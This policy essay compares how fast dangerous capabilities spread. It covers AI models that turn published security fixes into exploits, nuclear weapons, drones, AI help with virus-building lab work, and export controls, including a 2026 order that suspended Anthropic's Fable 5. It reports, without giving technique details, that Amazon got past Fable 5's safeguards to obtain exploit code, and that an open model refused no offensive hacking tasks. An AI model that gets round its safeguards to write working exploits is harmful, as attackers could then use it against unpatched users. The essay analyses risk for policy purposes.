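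Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, tested how far AI shortens the time it takes to turn a published fix into an exploit. They gave Anthropic's models 18 Firefox fixes. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Opus 4.8 built two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each. The median fix had been public for 19 days before Mozilla shipped it to users. Microsoft does not publish the source code for Windows, but Mythos Preview still built eight full exploits from 21 Windows fixes, at an average cost of about $2,000, while Opus 4.8 built none.

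Less than five months later, an open model could do something similar. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes tests in which GLM-5.3 attacked the whole Firefox browser, whereas Xiao and colleagues had tested only one component. For each of the six versions Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, GLM-5.3 produced a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. No company that hosted the model, including Z.ai, stopped the work.

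The cost of about $1,000 per version excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, much of it on building a realistic test environment. That averages about $17,000 for each of the six versions, which an organised criminal group could still afford but a teenage hobbyist could not. The average falls towards $1,000 as the attacker reuses the set-up for more versions.

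The same approach failed against Google's Chrome after about another $100,000 of computation. Ament and colleagues warn that this is not strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so later attacks of this kind should be harder.

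Browser makers have responded by shipping fixes faster, and Firefox and Chrome now both release updates every week. If an exploit takes two days to build, a fix that waited 19 days for the next release left even the most careful users unprotected for 17 days. Weekly releases reduce that to at most five days. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers close the rest of the gap by keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship them.

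Updates to most software reach users more slowly than browser updates do. Microsoft's automatic service for companies typically takes seven days to offer a Windows update to 90% of a company's devices and does not force a restart until day 11. Industrial control systems and medical devices can wait far longer, because their operators update them only at fixed times. Finding more flaws makes these systems safer only once somebody installs the fixes, and until then each published fix helps attackers find the flaw it repairs.

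### How much harm has followed?

In April, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states, and Anthropic wrote that the fallout could be severe if such capabilities spread.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, revisits an argument he had made a few weeks earlier. He had written that GLM-5.3 was as capable as Mythos Preview by all measures and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. A wave of critical flaws then came to light in October, including one in the software-development platform GitLab, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain. By 30 October Lambert still largely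 held his view but was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

The quiet September after GLM-5.3 came out in August is weak evidence for his conclusion about what an open release in April would have done. GLM-5.3 did not match Mythos Preview on long attacks, and defenders had already had four and a half months to look for flaws. Attackers with Mythos Preview in April could have exploited flaws that had not yet been fixed, including hundreds of bugs in Mozilla's software.

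The October disclosures are also poor evidence that the pessimists were right, because defenders are often the first to find the flaws that get disclosed. To link GLM-5.3 to actual harm, investigators would have to identify the model used in particular attacks, which is difficult when it runs on the attacker's own computers. Attackers were also using open AI tools before they could download GLM-5.3. The week Z.ai announced the model, researchers at the security company Dream reported that open-source AI agents had played a part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

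## Which dangerous capabilities have spread slowly?

Nuclear weapons have spread to only nine states in the 81 years since the first test, whereas anyone could download the AI model GLM-5.3 on the day Z.ai published its parameters. Relatively few countries or groups have stealth aircraft, large armed drones or the ability to build a virus, even though access to uranium is not the main obstacle to acquiring them.

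### Nuclear weapons and the need for uranium

| State | First nuclear test | Time since the first American test |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4 years |
| Britain | October 1952 | 7 years |
| France | February 1960 | 15 years |
| China | October 1964 | 19 years |
| India | May 1974 | 29 years |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | 53 years |
| North Korea | October 2006 | 61 years |

Israel, the ninth nuclear-armed state, has never confirmed that it has the bomb. South Africa built six and dismantled them around 1990.

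The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb only four years after the United States, partly because Soviet spies worked inside the American project. Thermal cameras took far longer to reach phones. But after 1949 a new state built the bomb only about every eight years, and none has done so since 2006. No non-state armed group has had one in the 81 years since the first was built.

Not knowing how to design a bomb explains little of the delay in the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore began an experiment in which young physicists with no weapons experience tried to design a bomb from unclassified sources. Three of them produced a credible design in under three years, though they did not have to make the fissile material.

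Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that a bomb needs. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one weapon. A tonne of natural uranium contains about 7 kilograms, of which an enrichment plant typically recovers about 4, so one bomb takes around six tonnes. Processing that much in a year would take thousands of early centrifuges.

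*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that other countries can fairly easily notice nuclear reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists crossing a border. Civilian power stations also don't need bomb-grade uranium, so a country that makes it has few innocent explanations. The United States has nuclear energy agreements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel and promise not to enrich uranium themselves.

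Training an AI model also requires a scarce physical input, advanced chips. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. Once a model has been trained, however, copying it takes only storage, whereas each additional bomb needs another 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Even Kimi K3 fits on a single hard drive. Border detectors cannot identify the file, and people can use it to develop either drugs or poisons.

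Nuclear weapons have spread slowly partly because the material is scarce and partly because some states that could build them have chosen not to. Germany and Japan have had the industry to build a bomb for decades, but have relied on treaties and American protection instead. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, credits security guarantees with easing the fears of states that gave up the option of building one. Tracking uranium made it possible to check that these states kept their promises, and fewer might have made them without such checks.

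### Money and organisation

Horowitz uses what he calls adoption-capacity theory to explain why few navies adopted carrier warfare. The theory predicts how fast a military innovation spreads, based on its financial intensity and the organisational capital of armed forces. Financial intensity is what the innovation costs, which is lower if civilian industry already makes the parts. Organisational capital is an armed force's ability to change how it works, which tends to be lower in old organisations with a fixed idea of their main task.

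Innovations should spread most slowly when they are both expensive and disruptive to existing organisations, as aircraft carriers were. Rich states are likely to adopt expensive innovations that fit existing habits. Young organisations are likely to adopt cheap but disruptive ones before old organisations do, as happened with suicide bombing. Innovations that need little money and little organisational change should spread quickly.

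Gilli and Gilli (2016), in *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?*, applied similar reasoning to armed drones. They were answering a common worry that cheap drones would give poor countries advanced military power. Their objection was that the aircraft is a small part of the system:

- A single large drone such as the American Reaper needs 300 to 600 skilled people on the ground, in communications, computing and software.
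- A satellite link for flying beyond the horizon is part of a programme that costs billions of dollars.
- In Iraq in 2003, one Global Hawk surveillance drone helped to destroy 40% of the Iraqi tanks while flying 3% of the surveillance missions, but only because command centres processed its images and jets attacked the targets.
- Israel had flown drones since the 1970s but, in the Gillis' judgement, learned how to use them fully only after its poor showing against Hezbollah in 2006.

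One argument that drone strikes would not proliferate draws on *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), a journal article that disputes the wider assumption that military hardware spreads easily.

Stealth aircraft are the clearest example of slow spread. The American F-117, the first combat aircraft designed to be nearly invisible to radar, entered service in 1983. China became the second country to field a stealth aircraft 34 years later, with the J-20 in 2017, and Russia became the third after 37 years, with the Su-57 in 2020. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that even stolen plans don't help a country much if its companies lack the experience to build from them.

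Large drones have also spread slowly. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare*, Kreuzer checked the predictions of his dissertation, which used adoption-capacity theory, against ten years of drone wars. Strategic drones had spread little and smaller tactical drones had spread widely, largely as he had predicted.

The Turkish TB2 falls between those two classes and weakens the Gillis' case. It carries guided bombs and stays in the air for a day, but its operators usually control it from a ground station by direct radio link rather than by satellite. It costs a few million dollars, and around thirty countries have bought it. Turkey accepted a shorter range so that it could do without much of the supporting system the Gillis considered essential.

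#### The test of the FPV drone

FPV drones need even less support. The pilot watches the target on a screen and attacks it with the same drone, so no analyst has to interpret the images and no one has to call in a jet. The crew is a handful of people, and the link only has to reach a few miles. The Gillis' conclusion was therefore wrong as a forecast about strikes in general, though it holds for drones that need satellites and hundreds of staff.

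Jamming brings down about 90% of Ukraine's FPV drones, but they are cheap enough that an army can afford to lose most of them. At $407 each, ten drones for one hit cost about $4,000, while a tank costs millions. An article in The Diplomat (2016) argued that the spread of drones was unlikely to have lasting effects on international stability because rifle shots and off-the-shelf software could defeat the drones of the time. Sceptics were right about how easy drones would be to stop, but they judged each drone by its chance of surviving, which matters less at this price.

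*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) describes air warfare as a lasting contest between hiders and finders. The war in Ukraine has followed that pattern, as forces jammed radio-controlled drones and operators responded by controlling drones through fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot block. Drones have kept spreading, though the contest has made older ones less useful.

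Adoption-capacity theory better explains how drones have spread. FPV drones should spread quickly because they are cheap, civilian factories make the parts and a unit can use them without reorganising, and they did. The theory also fits the Islamic State, a young organisation that armed shop-bought drones before most armies did. But it doesn't explain why JNIM started six years after the Islamic State, since money and organisation were probably no greater obstacle for JNIM.

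Organisation also matters much more for using drones in large numbers than for a single strike. A militia can destroy a truck with one pilot and a workshop, but to use drones along a whole front, Ukraine needed factories that can make millions a year, purchasing platforms and a shared collection of combat footage. Trager makes the same distinction for autonomous weapons, writing that their software spreads by copying but that building the hardware for swarms may require a larger actor.

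### Building a virus by hand

The main obstacle to making a biological weapon may be tacit knowledge, the laboratory skill that is hard to write down. AI models already have a great deal of written knowledge. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four task sets that included an expert comparison.

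A laboratory trial gave a much less alarming result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks' hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' extra safety filters off, and 76 to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Both groups received the same four hours of training in using AI.

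Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and an inventory of materials that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

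The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three.

The AI group did better on some lesser measures. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps that made up the tasks. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. They added this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished.

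#### What the trial can and cannot rule out

The trial could easily have missed a small benefit. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but actual rates were far lower. With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13 for a statistically significant difference. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

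The laboratory tasks were easier than real life in some ways. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up equipment, the DNA task was simplified, and nobody had to join the steps into one continuous project. But even with full attendance, participants had only 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, and they could not study at home, whereas someone determined to cause harm might spend a year.

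The AI models also contributed to the failures. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks from the DNA task. In the first step, which could be done entirely at a computer, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and a method for joining them. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who asked for materials as having chosen correctly, and only 12 went on to succeed, which suggested that most had failed during the lab work.

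Many of the 56 had ordered several pieces, some right and some wrong. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%, instead of 12 in 56. If all 60 had started with correct advice and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have succeeded, twice the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory.

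Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and cope better with badly written questions. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger benefit on the DNA task. The newer models would help less with producing the virus, because much of that work is at the bench. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from text.

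#### How hard is the bench work?

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. A novice can learn to measure small volumes and keep samples sterile within days if supervised, or weeks if not. Learning to follow a long procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to work out why an experiment failed when no manual covers the problem takes years. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which American universities teach to well over 100,000 biology graduates a year.

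The trial supports them on the basic skills. More than half the novices without AI grew cells successfully, far more than the researchers expected. But only about one in seventeen of all participants finished the three core tasks. Most people can fail a series of steps even if each one is learnable. Someone with a 50% chance at each of four steps will complete all four about 6% of the time. Better advice raises the odds at every step, and raising them to 65% would increase the chance of finishing to about 18%.

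AI companies now treat their models as more useful to novices than the 2025 trial suggests. As a precaution, Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 classed the model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. The model scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology questions, on which the experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon. Its errors included dose figures that were guesses and quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten. Experts tended to catch these mistakes, while less experienced users carried them forward, much as happened to the novices choosing DNA in 2025.

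Two months later, Mythos 5.2 brought modest gains. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a 16-hour exercise in which teams planned biology projects with the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but no plan had yet scored above three out of ten for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model does not cross Anthropic's higher threshold, but doubts that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump. Anthropic was also evaluating its own model, with a small number of graders.

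### Predicting speed from four features

Capabilities that spread slowly differ from those that spread quickly in four ways: whether people can copy them as information, and what parts, skill and organisation they need. Someone who wants a capability can usually work on all four at once, so the lag is roughly the time the slowest one takes.

Knowledge of how to design a nuclear bomb spread within two decades, but the weapons spread more slowly because bomb-grade uranium was hard to obtain. Thermal cameras became common only once their sensors were cheap, and stealth aircraft spread only as countries developed the industry to build them. The Provisional IRA's organisation kept it from adopting suicide bombing.

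The rule works better as a checklist than as evidence, because it fits cases whose outcomes were already known. It also leaves out demand, and weak demand is probably the main reason the United States was slow to copy the Shahed. A capability that scores low on all four features can spread quickly once somebody wants it.

| Feature | Terminal guidance | Hacking model | Known pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
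| Copied as information | Yes, free software | Yes, once published | Partly, since written instructions leave out practice |
| Parts | $50–100 module and a cheap drone | Rented server | Laboratory, reagents and DNA |
| Skill | Up to a day's training for pilots | Enough to set up and direct the model | Weeks to years |
| Organisation | Weeks of fitting for each drone design | One person or a small team | Small team |
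| Slowest feature | Supply of modules | A developer willing to publish | Skill |

#### Terminal guidance

The rule predicts that terminal guidance will spread quickly between armies that can make electronics, which fits the experience of Russia and Ukraine. Parts are the obstacle for armed groups, because few militias can design a guidance module and tune it to a particular drone. Once somebody sells a finished module openly, no such obstacle remains for groups that already fly FPV drones. The year and a half Hezbollah took to adopt fibre-optic cable is a reasonable guide to how long they would then need.

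Sending hundreds of drones that coordinate with one another would take much longer, since organisation becomes the slow feature again.

#### Hacking models

Building a hacking model takes a large supply of chips and a team of researchers, so it resembles a nuclear programme more than a drone workshop. But once a single developer publishes one, as Z.ai did, everyone else can download it and run it on a rented server.

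The need for skill still slows people down a little after they get the model, as Epoch AI's costly preparation for its Firefox attacks showed. But someone can package that preparation as software and share it, and it then spreads the same way the model does.

#### Pathogens

The skill that slows the spread of pathogen work is a more fragile barrier than uranium enrichment, because AI can't enrich uranium but can turn skill into information that people can copy. A model that reliably spotted a novice's mistakes would supply part of the judgement that now takes years to acquire. The remaining obstacle would be manual work, much of which Jia and colleagues think people can learn within weeks.

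Machines may take over some of the manual work too. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and run the instruments. People built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and fixed several breakdowns. The demonstrations used only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells, and Turner notes that they don't establish that a novice could do dangerous work with the laboratory. An automated laboratory is also expensive and sits in one place, so the work would be limited by parts rather than skill, and parts are easier to monitor.

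Repeating the 2025 trial with current models would be the most direct way to find out how much the skill barrier has fallen. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would expect human-caused outbreaks to be about twice as likely if a future trial found a much larger effect than the 2025 one, with AI making novices five times as successful.

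## How much delay do export and access controls buy?

Controls on machines, which officials can count, have delayed some buyers by six months to several years. Controls on information have slowed ordinary users much more than determined ones, who could usually find a copy. Controls on access to closed AI models fall between the two. In June 2026 an American order led Anthropic to cut everyone off from two models within hours, but the cutoff lasted less than three weeks.

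### Armed drones

In 1987 the G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal agreement to limit the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Its 35 members have agreed to refuse almost every export of a missile or pilotless aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, over 300 kilometres. The American Reaper drone can carry about 1,700 kilograms, so the United States treated it much like a cruise missile. For years Britain was the only other country with armed Reapers.

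The refusals worked as long as buyers had no other supplier. Before 2011, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. Horowitz and two colleagues counted 18 more countries that got them between 2011 and 2019. Eleven of them bought from China, which is not an MTCR member.

In 2014 the United States declined to sell Predator drones to Jordan. By 2016 Jordan was buying armed CH-4B drones from China, so the refusal delayed it by about two years. The Chinese drones seem to have been worse, because Jordan put them up for sale in 2019.

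Turkey wanted armed American drones for its war against Kurdish militants, but from about 2008 it met resistance in Congress. Its own TB2 drone first fired a guided weapon in a test in December 2015, about seven years later. Turkey had started developing drones before the refusal, so part of that time would have passed anyway. The TB2 carries only 150 kilograms, well under the MTCR's limit, so Turkey could sell it abroad despite being a member. The American refusal probably delayed one buyer by a few years and helped create a supplier that Washington doesn't control.

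Canada suspended exports of the TB2 drone's camera turret in October 2020, after Azerbaijan used TB2s against Armenian forces. Baykar, the drone's manufacturer, tested a Turkish turret the following month. Turkey still pressed Canada to lift the ban, which suggests that the Canadian turret was better. Canada lifted it in early 2024.

In July 2020 the United States relaxed its export policy to allow case-by-case sales of large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour, a class that includes the Reaper. By then China's drone exports had removed much of the reason for refusing such sales.

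### Computer boards and motors

NVIDIA stopped shipping to Russia in March 2022, soon after the United States and its allies restricted chip exports there. Ukrainian investigators have kept finding its Jetson boards in Russian drones, from the Lancet in 2023 to the Molniyas that attacked Zaporizhzhia in 2026. NVIDIA designs the boards for robots, students and hobbyists, and shops worldwide stock them. A buyer in a third country can order a few hundred without attracting attention.

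Export controls have raised the prices Russia pays. Heli Simola, an economist at the Bank of Finland, calculated that between 2021 and 2024 the price of restricted goods that China sold to Russia rose by 87%, against 9% for similar goods sold elsewhere. If the price of a $300 board rose by the same proportion, it would cost about $260 more. That is little compared with the price of a $50,000 Lancet drone, but it is almost as much as a whole basic Molniya drone cost in 2024. So the controls probably haven't kept self-guidance away from Russia, but they may have limited how many cheap drones have it.

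Since September 2023, China has also required export licences for certain drone engines, thermal cameras, lasers and radio equipment. CSIS lists foreign export controls, above all China's ban on selling key drone parts and microelectronics to Ukraine, among the forces shaping Ukraine's drone industry. Ukrainian factories kept buying Chinese parts through intermediaries while they developed domestic suppliers. In March 2025, eighteen months after the licensing rules began, Vyriy delivered its first 1,000 FPV drones with only Ukrainian-made components, though some raw materials and chips inside those components still came from abroad.

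In October 2024 China sanctioned Skydio, an American drone maker, and cut it off from its battery supplier. Skydio rationed customers to one battery per drone and said it did not expect new suppliers until the following spring. The expected delay was about half a year, for a part that many companies know how to make.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it without a licence was a crime. The government wanted to keep foreign armies and criminals from hiding their messages.

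In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. Copies reached other countries over the internet almost at once. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging anyone. The export rules did not cover printed books, so supporters published the program's source code on paper. In 1997 more than 70 volunteers in Europe scanned and corrected over 6,000 pages of a later version. The work took about 1,000 hours in total, or about two working days each.

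The export rules did restrain large companies, which had too much to lose by breaking them. Netscape gave American users of its web browser 128-bit encryption keys but gave foreign users keys with an effective length of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used spare computers to try enough of them to read a Netscape message within eight days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so searching for a 128-bit key would have taken about 3 × 10²⁶ times as long.

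By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 167 of them with strong encryption. The American government lifted most of its export restrictions in January 2000. The restrictions had delayed strong encryption by about five years for an ordinary person abroad with a standard browser, but hardly delayed a criminal willing to install PGP.

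In 2015, fifteen years after the restriction ended, researchers found that it had left ordinary users with a security flaw. More than a third of secure websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

### AI chips

Advanced AI chips should be among the easier machines to control because few companies can make them, each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a large training run needs thousands of them. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) traces the current policy to October 2022, when the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the chips used to train and run AI models.

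NVIDIA responded with the H800, a chip that moved data between processors slowly enough to stay within the limits. The United States banned its export to China a year later, but DeepSeek already had a stock. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Chips exported before a ban keep working for years, so this kind of control takes effect slowly.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers also brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That is about a tenth of the roughly 1.3 million main-generation chips that NVIDIA sold to the four largest American cloud companies that year. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips, or some 5,000 chips at roughly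 $30,000 each. Either the authorities catch only a small part of the trade or the think tank's estimate is too high. Chinese companies have also rented restricted chips in data centres outside China, which requires no smuggling.

Better methods reduce the computation needed to train a model to a given capability level, which gives a rough way to convert missing chips into time. If that computation falls sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a developer with 1/*k* of the computation it would otherwise have had must wait ln *k* / ln 6 years to reach the same level. The table also gives the delay for a threefold yearly reduction.

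| Share of computation left | Delay if methods save 6-fold a year | Delay if methods save 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 4.6 months | 7.6 months |
| One third | 7.4 months | 12 months |
| One tenth | 15 months | 25 months |

By this calculation, smuggling that doubled a developer's chip supply would shorten the delay by 4.6 months at the central rate, however many chips the developer started with. A control that removed half of a company's chips would delay a given capability by months, and only a near-total ban would delay it by more than a year. The calculation assumes that the developer's methods improve as fast as everyone else's. They may improve more slowly, because experiments also need chips, or faster, because a shortage gives the developer more reason to be efficient.

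The policy has also changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the United States blocked sales of the H20, another chip NVIDIA had designed for China, and it reversed the decision in July. That December President Trump said NVIDIA could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

### Switching off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use, with filters that blocked dangerous hacking requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted defenders. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called American officials on the night of 11 June with a report on how it had got past the safeguards.

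The next day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it could give either model to any foreign person anywhere, and threatening criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known use of American export controls against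 a particular frontier model.

#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it now needs an export licence. Just Security notes that the department had often sent such letters about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

Export controls are harder to justify for a chatbot. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the regulation the department cited covers military-intelligence users from a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, whereas the order applied to foreigners of every nationality. The department also relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. Under the export rules, a foreigner inside the United States receives an export only when someone releases the technology itself to them. A person who types a question into Fable 5 never sees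 its parameters, and the department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The government's best answer is that rivals could use Fable 5's replies to train their own models, a process called distillation. But the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer could reconstruct some of its source code. The essay argues that distillation is no different. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the legal authority was plausible and the facts were unclear.

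Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June and asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). A legal technology company sued on 23 June.

#### Eighteen days

Lutnick loosened the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that organisations on an approved list could use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 remained unavailable, and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, eighteen days after it imposed them, and users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for and address security risks.

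The order did not delay the spread of the behaviour that prompted it, because other models could already do the same. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an incentive to play the problem down, but it named the models, so outsiders with the report could check the claim.

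During the eighteen days, Anthropic trained a better filter with the government's help. The company says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new filter also stops more harmless requests than the old one during ordinary programming.

The order could not restrict Chinese developers. Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to its subscribers on 13 June, the day after Lutnick's letter, and published the parameters on 16 June under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, according to Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026). The government had shut down Fable 5 over a single narrow way round its refusals. The nonprofit SaferAI later found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

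GLM-5.2 was no replacement for Fable 5, though. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Fable 5 scored 1,587 points on a test of business documents, Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1,356 and GLM-5.2 scored 1,266. On the usual scale for such ratings, Fable 5's work would beat GLM-5.2's about 86% of the time, and Opus 4.8's would beat it about 63% of the time. Opus 4.8 stayed on sale throughout, so customers who lost Fable 5 did not have to turn to a Chinese model.

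#### A switch that only turns everything off

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where goods pass through physical chokepoints and inspectors track them by serial number. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* suggests that access to a model in the cloud may be harder to control than software that people download.

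The June order fits neither account well. Anthropic shut off two closed models worldwide in one evening, which no government could do to PGP or GLM-5.2. But Anthropic couldn't keep the models available to Americans alone, so the order also cut off the defenders whom Mythos 5 was meant to help. Shutting off a model works only while its parameters stay secret and no rival has an equally good one, which for most capabilities means months.

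### Thirty days before release

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that called for voluntary government tests of the most advanced models before release. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes the resulting framework, which officials showed to companies in August. Developers can submit a closed model for a review of up to 30 days, during which they limit their employees' access to it and log who uses it. The framework excludes open-weight models and, by its terms, does not restrict them after release.

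A month-long prerelease review gives officials and chosen partners a month with the model before criminals get it. It also delays distillation by a month, but it doesn't slow a rival that is building its own model.

The voluntary framework excludes open-weight models, whose release nobody can reverse. It would have had little influence over Chinese developers anyway. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Z.ai did hold back GLM-5.3's parameters for eleven days that month, but by its own choice. The exclusion matters more for American developers, who might take part.

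By mid-August the White House was reportedly preparing to include powerful open-weight models in its framework for testing AI models, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government still had not published the framework, so outsiders could not check whether it had changed.

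### What would have happened anyway

Measuring how long a control delays a buyer requires knowing when the buyer would have got the capability without it, which nobody can observe. The time the buyer took to get around the control can be used instead, but it can overstate or understate the delay.

| Control | Measured time | Why the real delay may differ |
|---|---|---|
| American refusal to sell Jordan drones | About 2 years | Jordan got a worse drone, so it may have waited longer for an equal one |
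| American resistance to arming Turkey | About 7 years | Turkey was already developing its own drones |
| Chinese licences on drone parts | 18 months to a fully Ukrainian FPV drone | Intermediaries kept supplying parts, and wartime demand was driving local production anyway |
| 40-bit limit on exported browsers | About 5 years | Few people used encryption at first, and determined users had PGP |
| Limits on AI chips for China | Months, by calculation | Nobody knows how many chips Chinese developers have, or how many they would have bought |
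| Order against Fable 5 | 18 days | Other models already had the capability in question |

Comparing a buyer blocked by controls with a similar buyer who faced none would help estimate the delay, but such pairs are rare. Britain could buy armed Reapers while Jordan could not buy Predators, but Britain also had more money, more trained staff and a closer alliance with Washington.

The delay from chip controls is the hardest to estimate. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the frontier by about six months, but that lag alone doesn't show how much delay the controls cause. Without them, the lag might be zero, or it might still be six months because Chinese developers started later and copy the leaders. If Chinese developers' lag shrank some months after a large legal sale of chips, that might show the controls had been causing some of it, but algorithms and budgets would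 be changing at the same time.

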